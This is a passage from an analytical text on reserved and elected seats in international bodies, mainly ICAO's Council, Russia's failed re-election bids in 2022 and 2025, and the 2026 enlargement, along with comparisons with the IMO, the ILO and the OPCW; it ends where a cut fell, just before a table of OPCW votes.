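Aircraft manufacturing might explain Part One's membership better than traffic does. Most of its regular members build airliners or have a large share in a company that does, including Brazil, Canada and Italy, which are hard to place near the top on traffic alone. Australia and Japan fit this pattern less well. The Convention refers to "air transport", which suggests airlines rather than manufacturers, but states can read it more broadly when they vote.

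The second category is worded more tightly, since it asks who makes the "largest contribution", but it does not seem to restrict voters any more than the first. ICAO's *Supporting Documentation for the Election of Four Additional Member States* (2026) lists every candidate since 1947. From 1980 to 2019, exactly one Nordic country stood in Part Two at each election, in a repeating 15-year cycle of Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland and Iceland. Changes in their contributions to air navigation cannot explain this cycle. The Nordic countries share a seat by rotation, and the country whose turn it is stands in the category that suits the arrangement. ICAO's rules accommodate this, and a delegation on the Council can include nationals of the other countries in its rotation group.

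### Who has sat in Part One, 1947 to 2019

The next table gives the main changes in the Council's size and in Part One. The three figures in the third column are the seats in Parts One, Two and Three.

| Election | Council seats | Seats by part | Elected in Part One |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 21 | 8, 7, 6 | Belgium, Brazil, Canada, France, Mexico, Netherlands, United Kingdom, United States |
| 1956 | 21 | 8, 7, 6 | Australia and Sweden replace Belgium and Mexico |
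| 1962 | 27 | 9, 9, 9 | Italy joins; Norway replaces Sweden |
| 1965 | 27 | 9, 9, 9 | West Germany and Sweden replace the Netherlands and Norway |
| 1968 | 27 | 9, 9, 9 | Japan replaces Sweden |
| 1971 | 27 | 9, 9, 9 | Soviet Union replaces Australia |
| 1973 (extra seats) | 30 | 10, 10, 10 | Netherlands joins |
| 1974 and 1977 | 30 | 10, 10, 10 | Australia replaces the Netherlands |
| 1980 to 2001 | 33 | 10, 11, 12 | No change, except that Russia succeeds the Soviet Union |
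| 2003 (extra seats) | 36 | 10, 13, 13 | No change |
| 2004 to 2019 | 36 | 11, 12, 13 | China joins |

Brazil, Canada, France, the United Kingdom and the United States appear in every row. Norway's and Sweden's places in the 1950s and 1960s make more sense as one Scandinavian seat, since Denmark, Norway and Sweden shared an airline, SAS.

Competition for Part One was strong at first. In 1947, 11 states ran for eight seats. Argentina, Australia and China lost, but ICAO lists all three among the winners of Part Two. By 1956, 15 states claimed to be of chief importance, including the Philippines and Venezuela. Seven lost, but four of them (Belgium, India, Italy and Mexico) then won seats in Part Two. In 1959 Mexico lost both ballots, 12 years after the Assembly had ranked it among the world's eight leading air transport states.

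Contests for Part One then became rare. In 1962, 1965 and 1968 it had as many candidates as seats, and after two contests in the 1970s the same was true at all 15 elections from 1977 to 2019. States presumably settle the list in private beforehand, since exactly 10 or 11 governments are unlikely to think themselves important enough every time. Part Two had no surplus candidates from 1995 to 2019 either, so in those years candidates lost only in Part Three, which had more candidates than seats at every election from 2004 onwards.

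Each candidate on the list still needs a majority to win a seat, even if it has no rival. Russia ran unopposed in 2022 and again in 2025, and failed to get a majority both times.

### Making room for the Soviet Union and China

The Soviet Union joined ICAO in 1970 and first stood for the Council in 1971. Ten states competed for the nine seats in Part One, and the Soviet Union won one while Australia lost. Australia then stood in Part Two and won a seat, so the Netherlands, which had been elected in Part Two three years earlier, lost its place on the Council.

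Australia was elected in Part One in 1968, lost its place there in 1971, and regained it in 1974. It has stayed in Part One since. Nothing suggests that Australian aviation had collapsed between 1968 and 1971. In 1971 the Assembly had nine seats for ten plausible candidates, so it had to leave one out.

In January 1973 an amendment came into force that enlarged the Council from 27 to 30 seats, and the Assembly met in a special session to fill one extra place in each part. The Netherlands was the only candidate for the place in Part One, so it returned as a state of chief importance in air transport less than two years after the Assembly had declined to elect it for its navigation facilities. In 1974 it stood in Part One again, but there were 11 candidates for ten seats, and it lost and had to try Part Two.

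China's promotion was much smoother. The government in Taipei had stood for election as China in earlier decades, and the Council recognised Beijing's representatives in November 1971. China stood for election in Part Two at every election from 1974 to 2001, while its airlines grew from almost nothing into some of the largest in the world. In 2004 the Assembly raised Part One from 10 seats to 11 and reduced Part Two from 13 to 12. China moved to Part One, and all ten existing members kept their seats.

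The IAEA had made room for China in much the same way, but it had to amend its treaty. ICAO's treaty sets only the total size of the Council, so the Assembly could vote in the opening days of the session to change how the seats are divided. This makes the ICAO rule much easier to keep up to date, but it also gives the leading states less protection, because the Assembly could shrink Part One as easily as it enlarged it.

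Changing the total number of seats is as slow at ICAO as at the IAEA. The amendment for 30 seats took less than two years to come into force, the one for 33 took more than five, and the one for 36 took 12, from October 1990 to November 2002. That last amendment needed 108 ratifications, a number that stayed the same while ICAO's membership grew. If the Convention had required ratification by two-thirds of current members, as the IAEA Statute does, the amendment would have needed about 125 ratifications by 2002 and taken even longer.

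Part One's share of the Council fell from 38 per cent in 1947 (8 of 21 seats) to 31 per cent in 2019 (11 of 36), because most of the new seats went to the other two parts. The leading air transport states have never had enough seats to decide anything on the Council by themselves. At the IAEA, designated members now hold 37 per cent of the Board.

### Large aviation states outside Part One

If ICAO ranked states by airline traffic, Part One would have different members. The United States and China would be at the top on almost any measure. The United Arab Emirates would be close behind them on international traffic, and Qatar, Turkey, South Korea and Singapore would rank well above Italy. Alitalia, Italy's national airline, stopped flying in 2021 after years of losses, and Lufthansa now owns a large share of its successor. Spain has bigger airlines than Italy, and its airports handle more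 passengers. India has one of the world's largest domestic markets.

In 2019, India, Singapore, Spain and Saudi Arabia ran for seats in Part Two. South Korea, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates ran in Part Three, the category for geographic representation, against states including Equatorial Guinea and Zambia. South Korea tried Part Two in 1992 but has run in Part Three at every election since 2001, as the Emirates has since 2007.

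These states lose very little by staying out of Part One. A Council member has one vote and a three-year term whichever ballot elected it, and the Convention gives members elected in Part One no extra powers. The benefit of moving up is prestige, but the state would have to run against a country that has held its place for decades and has many supporters, some of whom the challenger will need on other matters.

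If India had entered Part One in 2019, there would have been 12 candidates for 11 seats, and either India or one of the existing members would have lost. If Italy had lost, the rules would have put it straight into Part Two, where India's departure would have left 11 candidates for 12 seats. Italy would have taken the empty seat, and the Council would have had the same 36 members. India would have lost a good deal of goodwill just to trade categories with Italy, which would have been publicly humiliated but kept its vote.

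Part Three is usually contested, so the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and South Korea run some risk there and would be safer in an uncontested Part Two seat. But moving to Part Two would create a contest there too. Each of the three also has a strong claim to be one of the leading aviation countries in its region, and can rely on votes from the many smaller countries that depend on the airports in Dubai, Doha and Seoul for connections.

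Part One has stayed stable partly because it makes little difference which part a state is elected in. Governments already in Part One value the label, but other countries with a good claim to it have found it easier to win a seat in another part. India has stood in Part One only once, in 1956, when it lost and was then elected in Part Two the same week.

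## Russia's lost ICAO seat and the 2026 enlargement

When the Assembly met in Montréal in September 2022, the 11 states that had held Part One's seats since 2004 all stood again, unopposed. The vote would normally have been a formality, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine seven months earlier made the outcome uncertain.

### The 2022 vote

On 1 October, 170 states voted, so each candidate needed 86 votes for a majority. According to ICAO's *Minutes of the Plenary Meetings* (2023), ten of the candidates received between 144 and 158 votes, while Russia received 80.

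The ballot was secret, but Russia's opponents had made two main complaints, one of them about the war. The trade publication FlightGlobal reported that Ukraine's delegation told the Assembly the fighting had destroyed airports, runways and the only Antonov An-225, a giant freighter. The delegation also recalled Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile had brought down over eastern Ukraine in 2014.

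The other complaint was about aircraft registration. Russian airlines were flying hundreds of Western-built aircraft leased from foreign owners, and most of the planes were registered in Bermuda or Ireland. When sanctions forced the owners to end the leases, Russia let its airlines put the aircraft on the Russian register and keep flying them. ch-aviation, an airline data service, reported the accusation that this dual registration broke the Chicago Convention, under which an aircraft cannot be validly registered in two states. The state of registration certifies that an aircraft is fit to fly, so dual registration makes it unclear whose inspectors are responsible.

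Russia's delegate immediately asked for another ballot to fill the eleventh seat. The Assembly's Rule 60, which provides for further ballots when too few candidates reach a majority, seemed to entitle him to one. ICAO's legal director advised that the rule did not apply because it refers to unsuccessful "Contracting States" in the plural, and Russia was the only unsuccessful candidate. He added that the Assembly had set 11 as a maximum, so it did not have to fill every seat.

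The argument from the rule's use of the plural is weak, because a rule about candidates that fall short would normally cover one as well as several. China's delegate read the rule as Russia did. But under Russia's reading, the Assembly might have had to keep voting until Russia won or withdrew, because the rule has no way to end a series of ballots with a single candidate. South Africa's delegate was probably right that the drafters had not foreseen such a case.

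The Assembly's president, Poppy Khoza, who also headed South Africa's civil aviation authority, ruled against Russia. The French representative also objected to Russia's request, and NDTV quoted him as saying, "If we don't like the result, we don't ask for another vote." When Russia appealed, delegates voted by raising their nameplates, and a clear majority supported Khoza's ruling. Venezuela and Eritrea had wanted a secret vote. Russia had been only six votes short, and some of the states that had backed it in secret may not have wanted to do so publicly.

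Russia declined to stand in Part Two. Its delegate called the result purely political and unrelated to Russia's position in civil aviation, and claimed that Western countries had pressured other countries.

One Council seat was still empty. Khoza proposed moving it to Part Three, the ballot for geographic representation, and Spain's delegate agreed that there was no sense in leaving it vacant for three years. Nicaragua's delegate pointed out that the Assembly had based the numbers for the three parts on criteria, and suggested that a committee look into it first. The Assembly sided with Khoza and raised Part Three from 13 seats to 14. ICAO later described the decision as taken "on an exceptional basis", and it applied to that session only. Fourteen states stood for the 14 seats, and all won. The Assembly also asked the Council to review the election rules.

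### Three defeats in 2025

Rosaviatsia, Russia's aviation regulator, called the defeat "political and temporary" and said Russia would go on working in ICAO. By the next election, in September 2025, ICAO had listed Russia as a country with safety problems, according to the Ukrainian magazine Zbruč's *Росії не дозволили повернутися до керівних органів ICAO* (2025). The Council had also condemned Russia for disrupting satellite navigation signals, which Moscow denies doing, according to The Herald's *Russia fails to win back UN aviation council seat in rebuke* (2025).

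This time Russia stood in all three parts. The figures for 2025 come from ICAO's *Minutes of the Plenary Meetings* (2026).

| Ballot | Candidates and seats | States voting | Votes needed for a majority | Russia's votes | Lowest winning total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, Part One | 11 for 11 | 170 | 86 | 80 | 144 (Canada) |
| 2025, Part One | 11 for 11 | 184 | 93 | 87 | 154 (United Kingdom) |
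| 2025, Part Two | 13 for 12 | 184 | 93 | 62 | 150 (Argentina) |
| 2025, Part Three | 15 for 14 | 183 | 92 | 63 | 139 (Belize) |

Russia won seven more votes in Part One than in 2022, and its transport ministry said that support for Russia had grown. But 14 more states voted, so Russia's share rose only from 47.1 to 47.3 per cent.

Russia asked for a second ballot again, and the president of the Assembly proposed following the 2022 decision. The Russian delegate objected that governments had agreed not to treat it as a precedent. This was only partly true, because in 2022 delegates had said so about moving the empty seat, not about the meaning of Rule 60. But Russia could fairly complain that nobody had fixed the problem, since the wording of Rule 60 had not changed in the three years since the Assembly asked for a review. A majority again supported the president.

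Russia then tried to have the empty seat moved to Part Two. With 13 seats for 13 candidates, it would have needed only 93 votes. With 12 seats, it also had to beat another candidate, which turned out to require more than 150 votes. The legal director said that adding a seat now would be unfair to states that might have stood in Part Two if they had known about it. This was a better argument than the one about the plural, and the Assembly again voted against Russia.

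Russia's drop from 87 votes in Part One to 62 in Part Two suggests that some of its support was conditional. A government could vote for all 11 candidates in Part One, but in Part Two it had 12 votes for 13 candidates, so a vote for Russia meant leaving out at least one other state. Some governments may also have given up on Russia after it lost the first ballot.

The Assembly moved the empty seat to Part Three, as it had in 2022, although the earlier move was supposed to be a one-off. Russia was the only candidate to lose in that part too. Belize and Mali joined the Council for the first time.

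### Russia's objections and its opponents' reply

After the Part Two vote, Russia's transport ministry argued that most of the states in Part One depended on the United States and that the Council could no longer make balanced decisions. It wanted deep reforms to return ICAO to its technical work, according to the Russian-language broadcaster RTVI. The claim about dependence is hard to reconcile with China's place in Part One, which Russia's supporters did not oppose. The ministry also said that the governments that had voted for Russia represented the overwhelming majority of the world's people. The ballot was secret, so the ministry could not have known this for certain, and population does not affect a state's vote in the Assembly.

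Russia's opponents argued that its conduct in aviation disqualified it from the Council. Before the vote, a European Commission spokesperson said that a state which endangered passengers and broke international rules should not sit on the body responsible for upholding them. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia loses bid to secure seat on UN aviation authority council* (2025) reports that Ukraine's minister Kuleba accused Russia of flying uncertified aircraft and interfering with GPS. Russia had left the Council in 2022 because its three-year term ended and it failed to win another, although the same article says that ICAO "expelled" it.

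Russia argued that it was important in air transport. Its opponents hardly disputed this, but they questioned whether it could be trusted with a vote.

Russia has stayed in ICAO and kept using it. At the 2025 Assembly it wanted the organisation to act against Western sanctions on its aviation industry, arguing that a shortage of spare parts made flying less safe. Radio Svoboda, the Russian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, reported the foreign ministry's spokeswoman as saying that Russia was demanding this, not asking for it. Russia also fought a case over MH17 that Australia and the Netherlands had brought before the Council, which found Russia responsible in May 2025. Even with a seat, Russia could not have voted on that decision, because it was a party to the dispute.

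### Four more seats

While Russia was trying to regain its seat, governments were ratifying a protocol to enlarge the Council from 36 members to 40. The Assembly had adopted the protocol, an amendment to the Chicago Convention, in 2016. It needed 128 ratifications, two-thirds of the 191 states that belonged to ICAO at the time, and on 1 October 2025 it was still nine short. Ecuador became the 128th state to ratify on 12 June 2026, according to CAPA's *ICAO Council to expand from 36 to 40 member states* (2026), and the protocol took effect that day.

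The threshold stayed at 128, whereas the threshold for the IAEA's 1999 amendment rises with membership. This made almost no difference here, because ICAO has gained only two members since 2016 and a rising threshold would have been 129.

The content of the amendments probably mattered more. ICAO's protocol changes one number in Article 50(a). It does not divide the new seats among the three parts or assign any state to a region, so a government could ratify it without settling who would benefit. The IAEA amendment depends on an agreed list of areas. ICAO's simpler text still took almost ten years, even without organised opposition, because few governments treat a slightly larger Council as urgent.

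### The election of November 2026

The Assembly held an extraordinary session on 19 and 20 November 2026 to fill the four seats. The Council had recommended electing all four states in Part Three, whereas in 1973 and 2003 the Assembly had spread the extra seats over more than one part. In its paper, the Council argued that a single ballot would better observe Article 50(b), but it did not explain why that ballot had to be for Part Three. The Council added that the recommendation would not determine how it proposed to divide all 40 seats in 2028.

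Ethiopia, Türkiye, Oman and Indonesia won the seats. Ethiopia's foreign ministry, quoted by allAfrica, reported 133 votes each for Ethiopia and Türkiye, 125 for Oman and 110 for Indonesia. The Turkish aviation authority gave the same figure for Türkiye, out of 158 votes, according to Sonsöz's *Dışişleri Bakanlığı duyurdu* (2026). If 158 states voted, each candidate needed 80 votes.

Regional groups had organized support before the election. Türkiye was the only candidate from the European Civil Aviation Conference, a group of 44 states. Radio Generation's *AU congratulates Ethiopia on its election to the Global Aviation Council* (2026) quotes the African Union's commission chairperson saying that the continent had backed Ethiopia collectively. Like the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, Türkiye entered the Council through Part Three despite its large airline industry.

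Russia did not stand. Ukraine's ministry for infrastructure and transport credited pressure from Ukraine, the United States and European countries, according to Interfax-Ukraine. That may be right, though Ukraine has an interest in saying so. Russia had also won only 63 votes in Part Three 14 months earlier and had little reason to expect a better result. A new seat in Part One would have appealed to Russia more, since it had twice come within six votes of winning there. Putting all four seats in Part Three removed that chance, whether or not anyone on the Council intended it.

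Part One, the states of chief importance, now has 10 of the Council's 40 seats, or 25 per cent, down from 31 per cent in 2019. Part Three has 18. Part One's share fell first when the Assembly moved Russia's seat, and again when the Council grew without adding seats to Part One. The 2028 Assembly can reverse this without amending the treaty.

### Whether voters should be able to refuse a qualified state

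Russia still had a plausible technical claim to a Part One seat in 2025. It builds airliners, its airlines carry more than 100 million passengers a year, and the shortest routes between Europe and East Asia cross its territory. Its claim was weaker than before the war because Western countries had closed their airspace to its airlines, but Italy, which received 163 votes in the Assembly, had no stronger case on most of these measures.

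Refusing Russia a seat did not break the Convention. Article 50(b) requires "adequate representation" for states of chief importance as a group, and ten of them on the Council is arguably adequate. No single state has a right to a seat. The IAEA Board had much less discretion under its own Statute when it dropped South Africa in 1977. An election lets governments openly consider a state's conduct, without having to pretend that its technology has deteriorated.

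There is a good case for allowing this, because the Council adopts the rules on registration, airworthiness and navigation that Russia was accused of breaking. Governments have to trust each other's certificates every time a foreign aircraft lands, and giving a vote on those rules to a state that ignores them could damage that trust.

Voters need not be consistent, which is a drawback of filling these seats by election. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Later that month the Assembly elected the Soviet Union in Part One as usual. In 1989 it re-elected the United States, a year after an American warship had shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The comparison is imperfect, because those were single incidents and the complaints about Russia in 2025 concerned continuing breaches. Still, the three results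 are hard to explain by any one standard of conduct. Russia's exclusion depended on how many governments were angry enough to withhold their votes, and on the unsettled meaning of Rule 60.

No one has to tell Russia what it must do to regain the seat. A written condition, such as barring any state with an unresolved safety concern recorded by ICAO, would be fairer in that respect because a government could meet it. But it would probably hurt poor countries with few inspectors most, and it would give large states a reason to contest every adverse safety finding. A ballot at least lets voters distinguish governments that are unable to comply from those that refuse to.

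There is little sign that losing the seat changed Russia's behaviour. According to its opponents, it was still interfering with navigation signals and flying uncertified aircraft three years later. The vote did more to protect the Council's credibility than to enforce its rules. Russia later also failed to win re-election to the executive body of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

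For ICAO, the power to refuse a state a seat has been more of a safeguard than a defect, mainly because using it did the organisation so little harm. Russia remained a member, bound by the same Convention, and it has good reason to stay because its airlines need foreign governments to recognise their licences and certificates. An organisation that relied on a few states for materials or information it could not get elsewhere would run a much greater risk by letting voters turn one of them away.

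## Measured criteria in the shipping, labour and chemical weapons bodies

Delegates to the ICAO Assembly can vote on which states are of "chief importance" without consulting any figures, and the IAEA's experts could not agree on how to weigh the figures they had listed. Governments wrote something countable into the rules of three other bodies: merchant ships at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), industry at the International Labour Organization (ILO), and chemical production at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). They still fought over the seats, and the measure itself was sometimes the cause.

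### The largest ship-owning nations, 1959

A convention signed in 1948 created the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization (IMCO), which later became the IMO. Its Maritime Safety Committee prepared recommendations on matters such as ship construction, crews, collisions and dangerous cargoes. Under Article 28(a), the Assembly elected 14 committee members from nations with "an important interest in maritime safety". At least eight had to be "the largest ship-owning nations". The rest were to represent other interested countries, such as those supplying many seamen, and the major geographic areas.

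When the first Assembly prepared to vote in January 1959, the Secretary-General circulated a list of members ranked by registered tonnage, the combined size of the ships on each country's register. The figures came from Lloyd's Register of Shipping, a private body. Liberia was third and Panama eighth.

Liberia and Panama offered flags of convenience, which let foreigners register ships cheaply and under lighter rules than at home. Americans and Greeks owned much of the Liberian fleet. The United Kingdom proposed that the Assembly vote on each country separately, in the order of the list, until eight had a majority. Liberia and the United States wanted the seats to be decided by tonnage, but lost by 17 votes to 11. The Assembly then rejected Liberia by 14 votes to 11, with 3 abstentions, and Panama by 14 to 9, with 5 abstentions. France and West Germany, ninth and tenth on the list, took the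 last two places.

The British delegate said that the ships had to really belong to the country concerned, and that neither Liberia nor Panama could contribute much on safety. The American delegate replied that it made no sense to exclude two countries with 15 per cent of the world's active fleet between them. Both governments had commercial interests at stake, since British shipowners competed with ships registered cheaply in those countries and American owners registered ships there. In a written statement that the International Court of Justice later published, Liberia claimed that the "traditional" maritime nations were using the election to suppress commercial competition.

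Norway suggested measuring ownership by starting with a country's registered tonnage, subtracting the ships that foreigners owned, and adding the ships that its own nationals had registered abroad. Suppose that a country has 10 million tons on its register, that foreigners own 9 million of them, and that its own nationals have half a million tons under other flags. Its fleet would be 1.5 million tons by Norway's method and 10 million by Liberia's. France opposed using any formula, arguing that a private publisher's statistics, which nobody guaranteed, could not replace the Assembly's power to choose.

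### The Court's opinion and the two dissents

At Liberia's suggestion, the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether it had constituted the committee lawfully. The court answered on 8 June 1960, by nine votes to five, that the Assembly had not (*Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization*, 1960).

The majority first rejected several governments' argument that "elected" implies a choice, so the Assembly could turn a candidate down. The judges held that the word takes its meaning from its context, and that the article said at least eight members "shall be" the largest ship-owning nations. The drafting history supported this reading. The first draft, from 1946, gave the nine largest owners nine of 12 seats. India objected to their dominance, as it would object to the suppliers' dominance of the IAEA ten years later,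 and the drafters eventually settled on eight of 14. Every draft still gave the largest owners a majority. The drafts also said "selected" until the last days of the 1948 conference, when "elected" replaced it without any recorded discussion. The judges did not believe that governments had given the Assembly a new power in this way.

They then reasoned that the eight largest shipowning nations had an "important interest in maritime safety" by definition. Otherwise a majority could declare any shipping nation uninterested, whatever the size of its fleet, and the eight places would not be guaranteed.

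That left the meaning of "ship-owning". The judges chose registered tonnage for four main reasons:

1. IMCO's members already relied on it. The convention had come into force only once seven of its parties had at least a million gross tons each, and nobody had adjusted those figures for foreign ownership. The Assembly had also used registered tonnage in choosing Japan and Italy for IMCO's Council and in dividing the budget. Liberia would therefore pay as the third-largest fleet while having no seat for it.
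2. Earlier treaties on safety at sea treated a ship as belonging to the state that registered it.
3. Tracing the nationality of every shareholder would be impractical. The judges quoted the British delegate, who had himself called this "an unnecessarily complicated criterion".
4. Safety recommendations need the cooperation of the states with legal authority over the ships.

The fourth reason is the strongest, because it connects the measure to the committee's work. A new rule on lifeboats applies to a Liberian-registered tanker through Liberian law, even if its owner lives in New York. But this reason assumes that the state of registration controls its ships, and an American-run company managed Liberia's register largely from New York. The assumption is even weaker for some registers today. *From flags of convenience to flags of deceit*, a recent law article, argues that certain states are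 unwilling to control the ships they register, and that other states may refuse to recognise their flags.

In *Dissenting Opinion of President Klaestad* (1960), the Court's president held that the article set two conditions and that a state had to meet both. He held that only the Assembly could judge whether a state had an important interest in safety. He accepted that the Assembly might abuse this power, but thought this risk did not prove that the power did not exist. He did not need to decide what "ship-owning" meant, because on his reading the Assembly could reject Liberia either way.

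Moreno Quintana did take a position on ownership in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Moreno Quintana* (1960), arguing that only a "genuine link" between the owner and the flag shows where a ship belongs. He wrote that registering a ship is an administrative act, while a merchant fleet is part of a country's economy. He took the phrase "genuine link" from a 1958 convention on the high seas that was not yet in force. He also argued that if the drafters had wanted Lloyd's figures to settle the matter, they would have had the eight appointed automatically instead of providing for an election.

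The Court's majority preserved more of the text's meaning than Klaestad's reading would have. He objected that the majority had made the safety condition superfluous, which is true for the eight largest owners, but the condition still applied to the other six members. On his reading, a hostile majority in the Assembly could have made the eight reserved places meaningless.

### How the shipping rule disappeared

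The Court's opinion was only advisory, but the Assembly accepted it in 1961 and elected a new committee. In September 1965 governments adopted an amendment, set out in IMO's *Resolution A.70(IV)* (1965), that enlarged the committee to 16 and required eight members to come "from among the ten largest shipowning States". The vote of January 1959 would have been lawful under that wording, because the eight states elected were all in the top ten and the two left out were Liberia and Panama. The Assembly could therefore again refuse a seat to two of the largest fleets, whether or not the drafters intended this.

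The amendment took effect on 3 November 1968, according to i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*. In October 1974 governments agreed to replace it with a version under which the committee would "consist of all the Members". East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1976), printed that version in full. Since it came into force on 1 April 1978, membership of the committee has not depended on fleet size.

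The IMO Council, which supervises the organisation's work between Assemblies, uses a looser criterion. IMO's *Amendments to the IMCO Convention* (1974) gave six of the Council's seats to the states with the "largest interest" in providing international shipping services, six to those with the largest interest in seaborne trade, and 12 to others with special interests, chosen to cover every region. The numbers are now 10, 10 and 20. "Interest" is not the same as tonnage, and the Assembly votes on the candidates. In 2023 Russia lost its long-held seat in the shipping services group, and Liberia won one.

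### India and "chief industrial importance"

The ILO dates from the 1919 peace settlement and adopts international labour standards. Its Governing Body has 56 full members, of whom 28 represent governments, 14 represent employers and 14 represent workers. Ten of the 28 government seats belong to the states "of chief industrial importance". When the ILO started, these states held eight of the 12 government seats.

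The committee that organised the ILO's first conference, held in Washington in 1919, drew up the first list from several indicators. Some were totals, such as the number of industrial workers, the horsepower of a country's machinery and the length of its railways. Others adjusted for size, such as horsepower per head and railway length per square kilometre. Per-head measures favoured Belgium and Switzerland. Totals favoured India, which had millions of industrial workers, one of the longest railway networks in the world and a huge number of seamen, but also a vast rural population that lowered its per-head figures.

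India was not on the list and protested. Under the peace treaty, such disputes went to the Council of the League of Nations, which put off changing the Governing Body until its first term was ending. The Council announced a new list in September 1922.

| List | States of chief industrial importance |
|---|---|
| 1919 | Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Switzerland, United Kingdom |
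| 1922 | Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, United Kingdom |
| Today | Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |

Denmark was only filling in for the United States, which had not joined. In 1922 India and Canada replaced Denmark and Switzerland, which gave members of the British Empire three of the eight seats. India was right on the question it had raised, because per-head figures show how industrialised a country is, while the treaty's criterion was the importance of its industry, which depends far more on size. A critic could still have said that Britain had gained a vote, since India's government answered to London.

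The League's Council settled which states were on the list but set no formula for later choices. Since 1946 the Governing Body has decided the list itself, but the ILO's constitution requires an impartial committee to consider the question first, and a state that disagrees can appeal to the full Conference. Neither the IAEA nor ICAO offers states as much protection. The committees have compared national economic statistics, such as output and the size of the workforce, but the constitution still does not specify which indicators to use or how to weight them.

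The ILO's constitution sets no date for reviewing which states hold the seats reserved for those of chief industrial importance. The Governing Body decides "as occasion requires", and the same ten states have held the seats since the 1980s. South Korea's factories now produce more than those of France, Italy or the United Kingdom, yet South Korea has to stand for election. The ILO's list therefore looks much like the IAEA's, even though the ILO's criterion is easier to measure. New statistics don't change the list unless the Governing Body reviews it, and the ten states on it have little reason to ask for a review.

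### An amendment that needs its losers' votes

In June 1986 the ILO's Conference adopted an amendment to abolish the reserved seats. It would double the number of government members to 56 and divide nearly all of those seats among Africa, the Americas, Asia and Europe. Each region would get 12 to 15 seats, with equal weight given to its number of member states, its population and its economic activity. A large economy would add to its region's share instead of securing a seat for its own country, and governments would elect every member.

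Many states ratified the amendment quickly. According to *Instrument for the amendment of the Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* in Verdragenbank (the Dutch government's treaty database), Benin ratified in December 1986, and Bangladesh, Bahrain, Barbados, Botswana and Burundi followed in 1987. Belgium and Austria had ratified by the middle of 1989. But the amendment takes effect only if two-thirds of the ILO's members, or 125 of 187, ratify it, including at least five of the ten states of chief industrial importance. Six of the ten can therefore block it by not ratifying.

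By the mid-2020s roughly two-thirds of all members had accepted the amendment, but only two of the ten, India and Italy, had. Those two and most of the other eight could expect to win elections in their regions without much trouble, so the reluctance of the eight is a little surprising. But a guaranteed seat takes no effort to keep, and an election always carries some risk, as Russia has found elsewhere.

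The matter was still open in 2026. The ILO's *تقرير رئيس مجلس الادارة 2025 2026* (2026), the annual report of the Governing Body's chair, has one entry on the status of ratification and another on the process for determining the states of chief industrial importance. Governments are apparently discussing how to apply the criterion even though most of them want to abolish it. The discussion is sensible because the ten states could hold their seats under the old rule for many more years.

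The 1999 IAEA amendment is also stalled, but it does not give the agency's designated members a veto of this kind. A government that supports the ILO amendment can at least see which countries are holding it up.

### The American withdrawal, 1977 to 1980

The ILO is also a better test than the IAEA of whether a guaranteed seat keeps a powerful state in an organisation. The United States stayed out for 15 years even though the ILO's founders had kept a seat for it. It joined in 1934 and from then on held one of the seats for states of chief industrial importance.

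In 1970 Congress withheld the United States' contributions to the ILO at the urging of George Meany, head of the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, who was angry that a Soviet official had been appointed to a senior ILO post. In 1975 the ILO's Conference admitted the Palestine Liberation Organization as an observer. A few months later, in November, Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal. His letter complained that employers' and workers' delegates from communist countries were not independent of their governments, that the ILO criticised human rights abuses selectively, that it condemned states without due process, and that it was becoming too political. The United States left in November 1977, and the ILO lost a quarter of its budget.

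Most of these complaints concerned the Conference, where every member state has the same number of delegates. The American seat on the Governing Body gave the United States no control over the Conference. A reserved seat on a small executive body does little for a state that keeps losing votes in the larger one. The American walkout from the IAEA in 1982 had a similar cause.

The United States returned in February 1980, after the ILO had become more careful about due process and had criticised some communist governments. The United States had leverage because losing its contributions had forced the ILO to cut staff and programmes. Its reserved seat may have made returning easier, because it could get the seat back without winning an election, but nothing suggests that the seat was the reason it returned.

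Germany, Italy and Japan also held such seats, and all three announced their withdrawal between 1933 and 1938. Their departures are weaker evidence, because the three governments were leaving the League of Nations at about the same time, for reasons unrelated to labour. Still, counting the United States, the ILO lost four states of chief industrial importance in less than half a century, and in each case the guaranteed seat was too small a benefit to keep the state in.

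### Chemical industry seats within each region

Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, divides the 41 seats on the OPCW's Executive Council among regions. Within each region, some seats go "as a rule" to the states with the most significant national chemical industry, "as determined by internationally reported and published data".

| Region | Seats | Reserved, as a rule, for the largest chemical industries |
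|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
| Western Europe and other states | 10 | 5 |
| Asia and Latin America in turn | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **41** | **16** |

The rules favour industry because the OPCW inspects civilian chemical plants as well as weapons sites, and states with many plants have more inspections to accept and more expertise to offer. Each region has its own ranking, so South Africa's industry has to compare well with Nigeria's or Algeria's but not with Germany's.

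The wording leaves the regional groups to decide which data to use and whether to measure sales, output, exports or the number of plants. Ireland and Switzerland would rank far higher if medicines counted as chemicals. The groups must also take "other regional factors" into account when they choose the industrial members. In practice, each group nominates its own candidates and the Conference of all member states normally approves them. Council terms last two years and the convention sets no limit on re-election, so the main industrial states stay on while the others take turns. China, India, Japan and South Korea have been more or less permanent members for Asia, as have France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States for the Western group.

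Russia was in the same position in Eastern Europe. It has the largest chemical industry in the group on almost any measure, and it sat on the Council from the start.

### Russia's four defeats at the OPCW

In November 2023 the Eastern European group had three seats to fill and four candidates, Lithuania, Poland, Russia and Ukraine, so the whole membership voted. Russia lost, as it had at ICAO the year before, and has lost every year since. The 2024 totals in the table come from 112.ua's *Russia has once again failed to secure a seat*, the 2025 totals mostly from Krychkovska's *Ukraine elected to Executive Council of Organisation for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2025), and the rest from *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026), by the Russian state news agency TASS.

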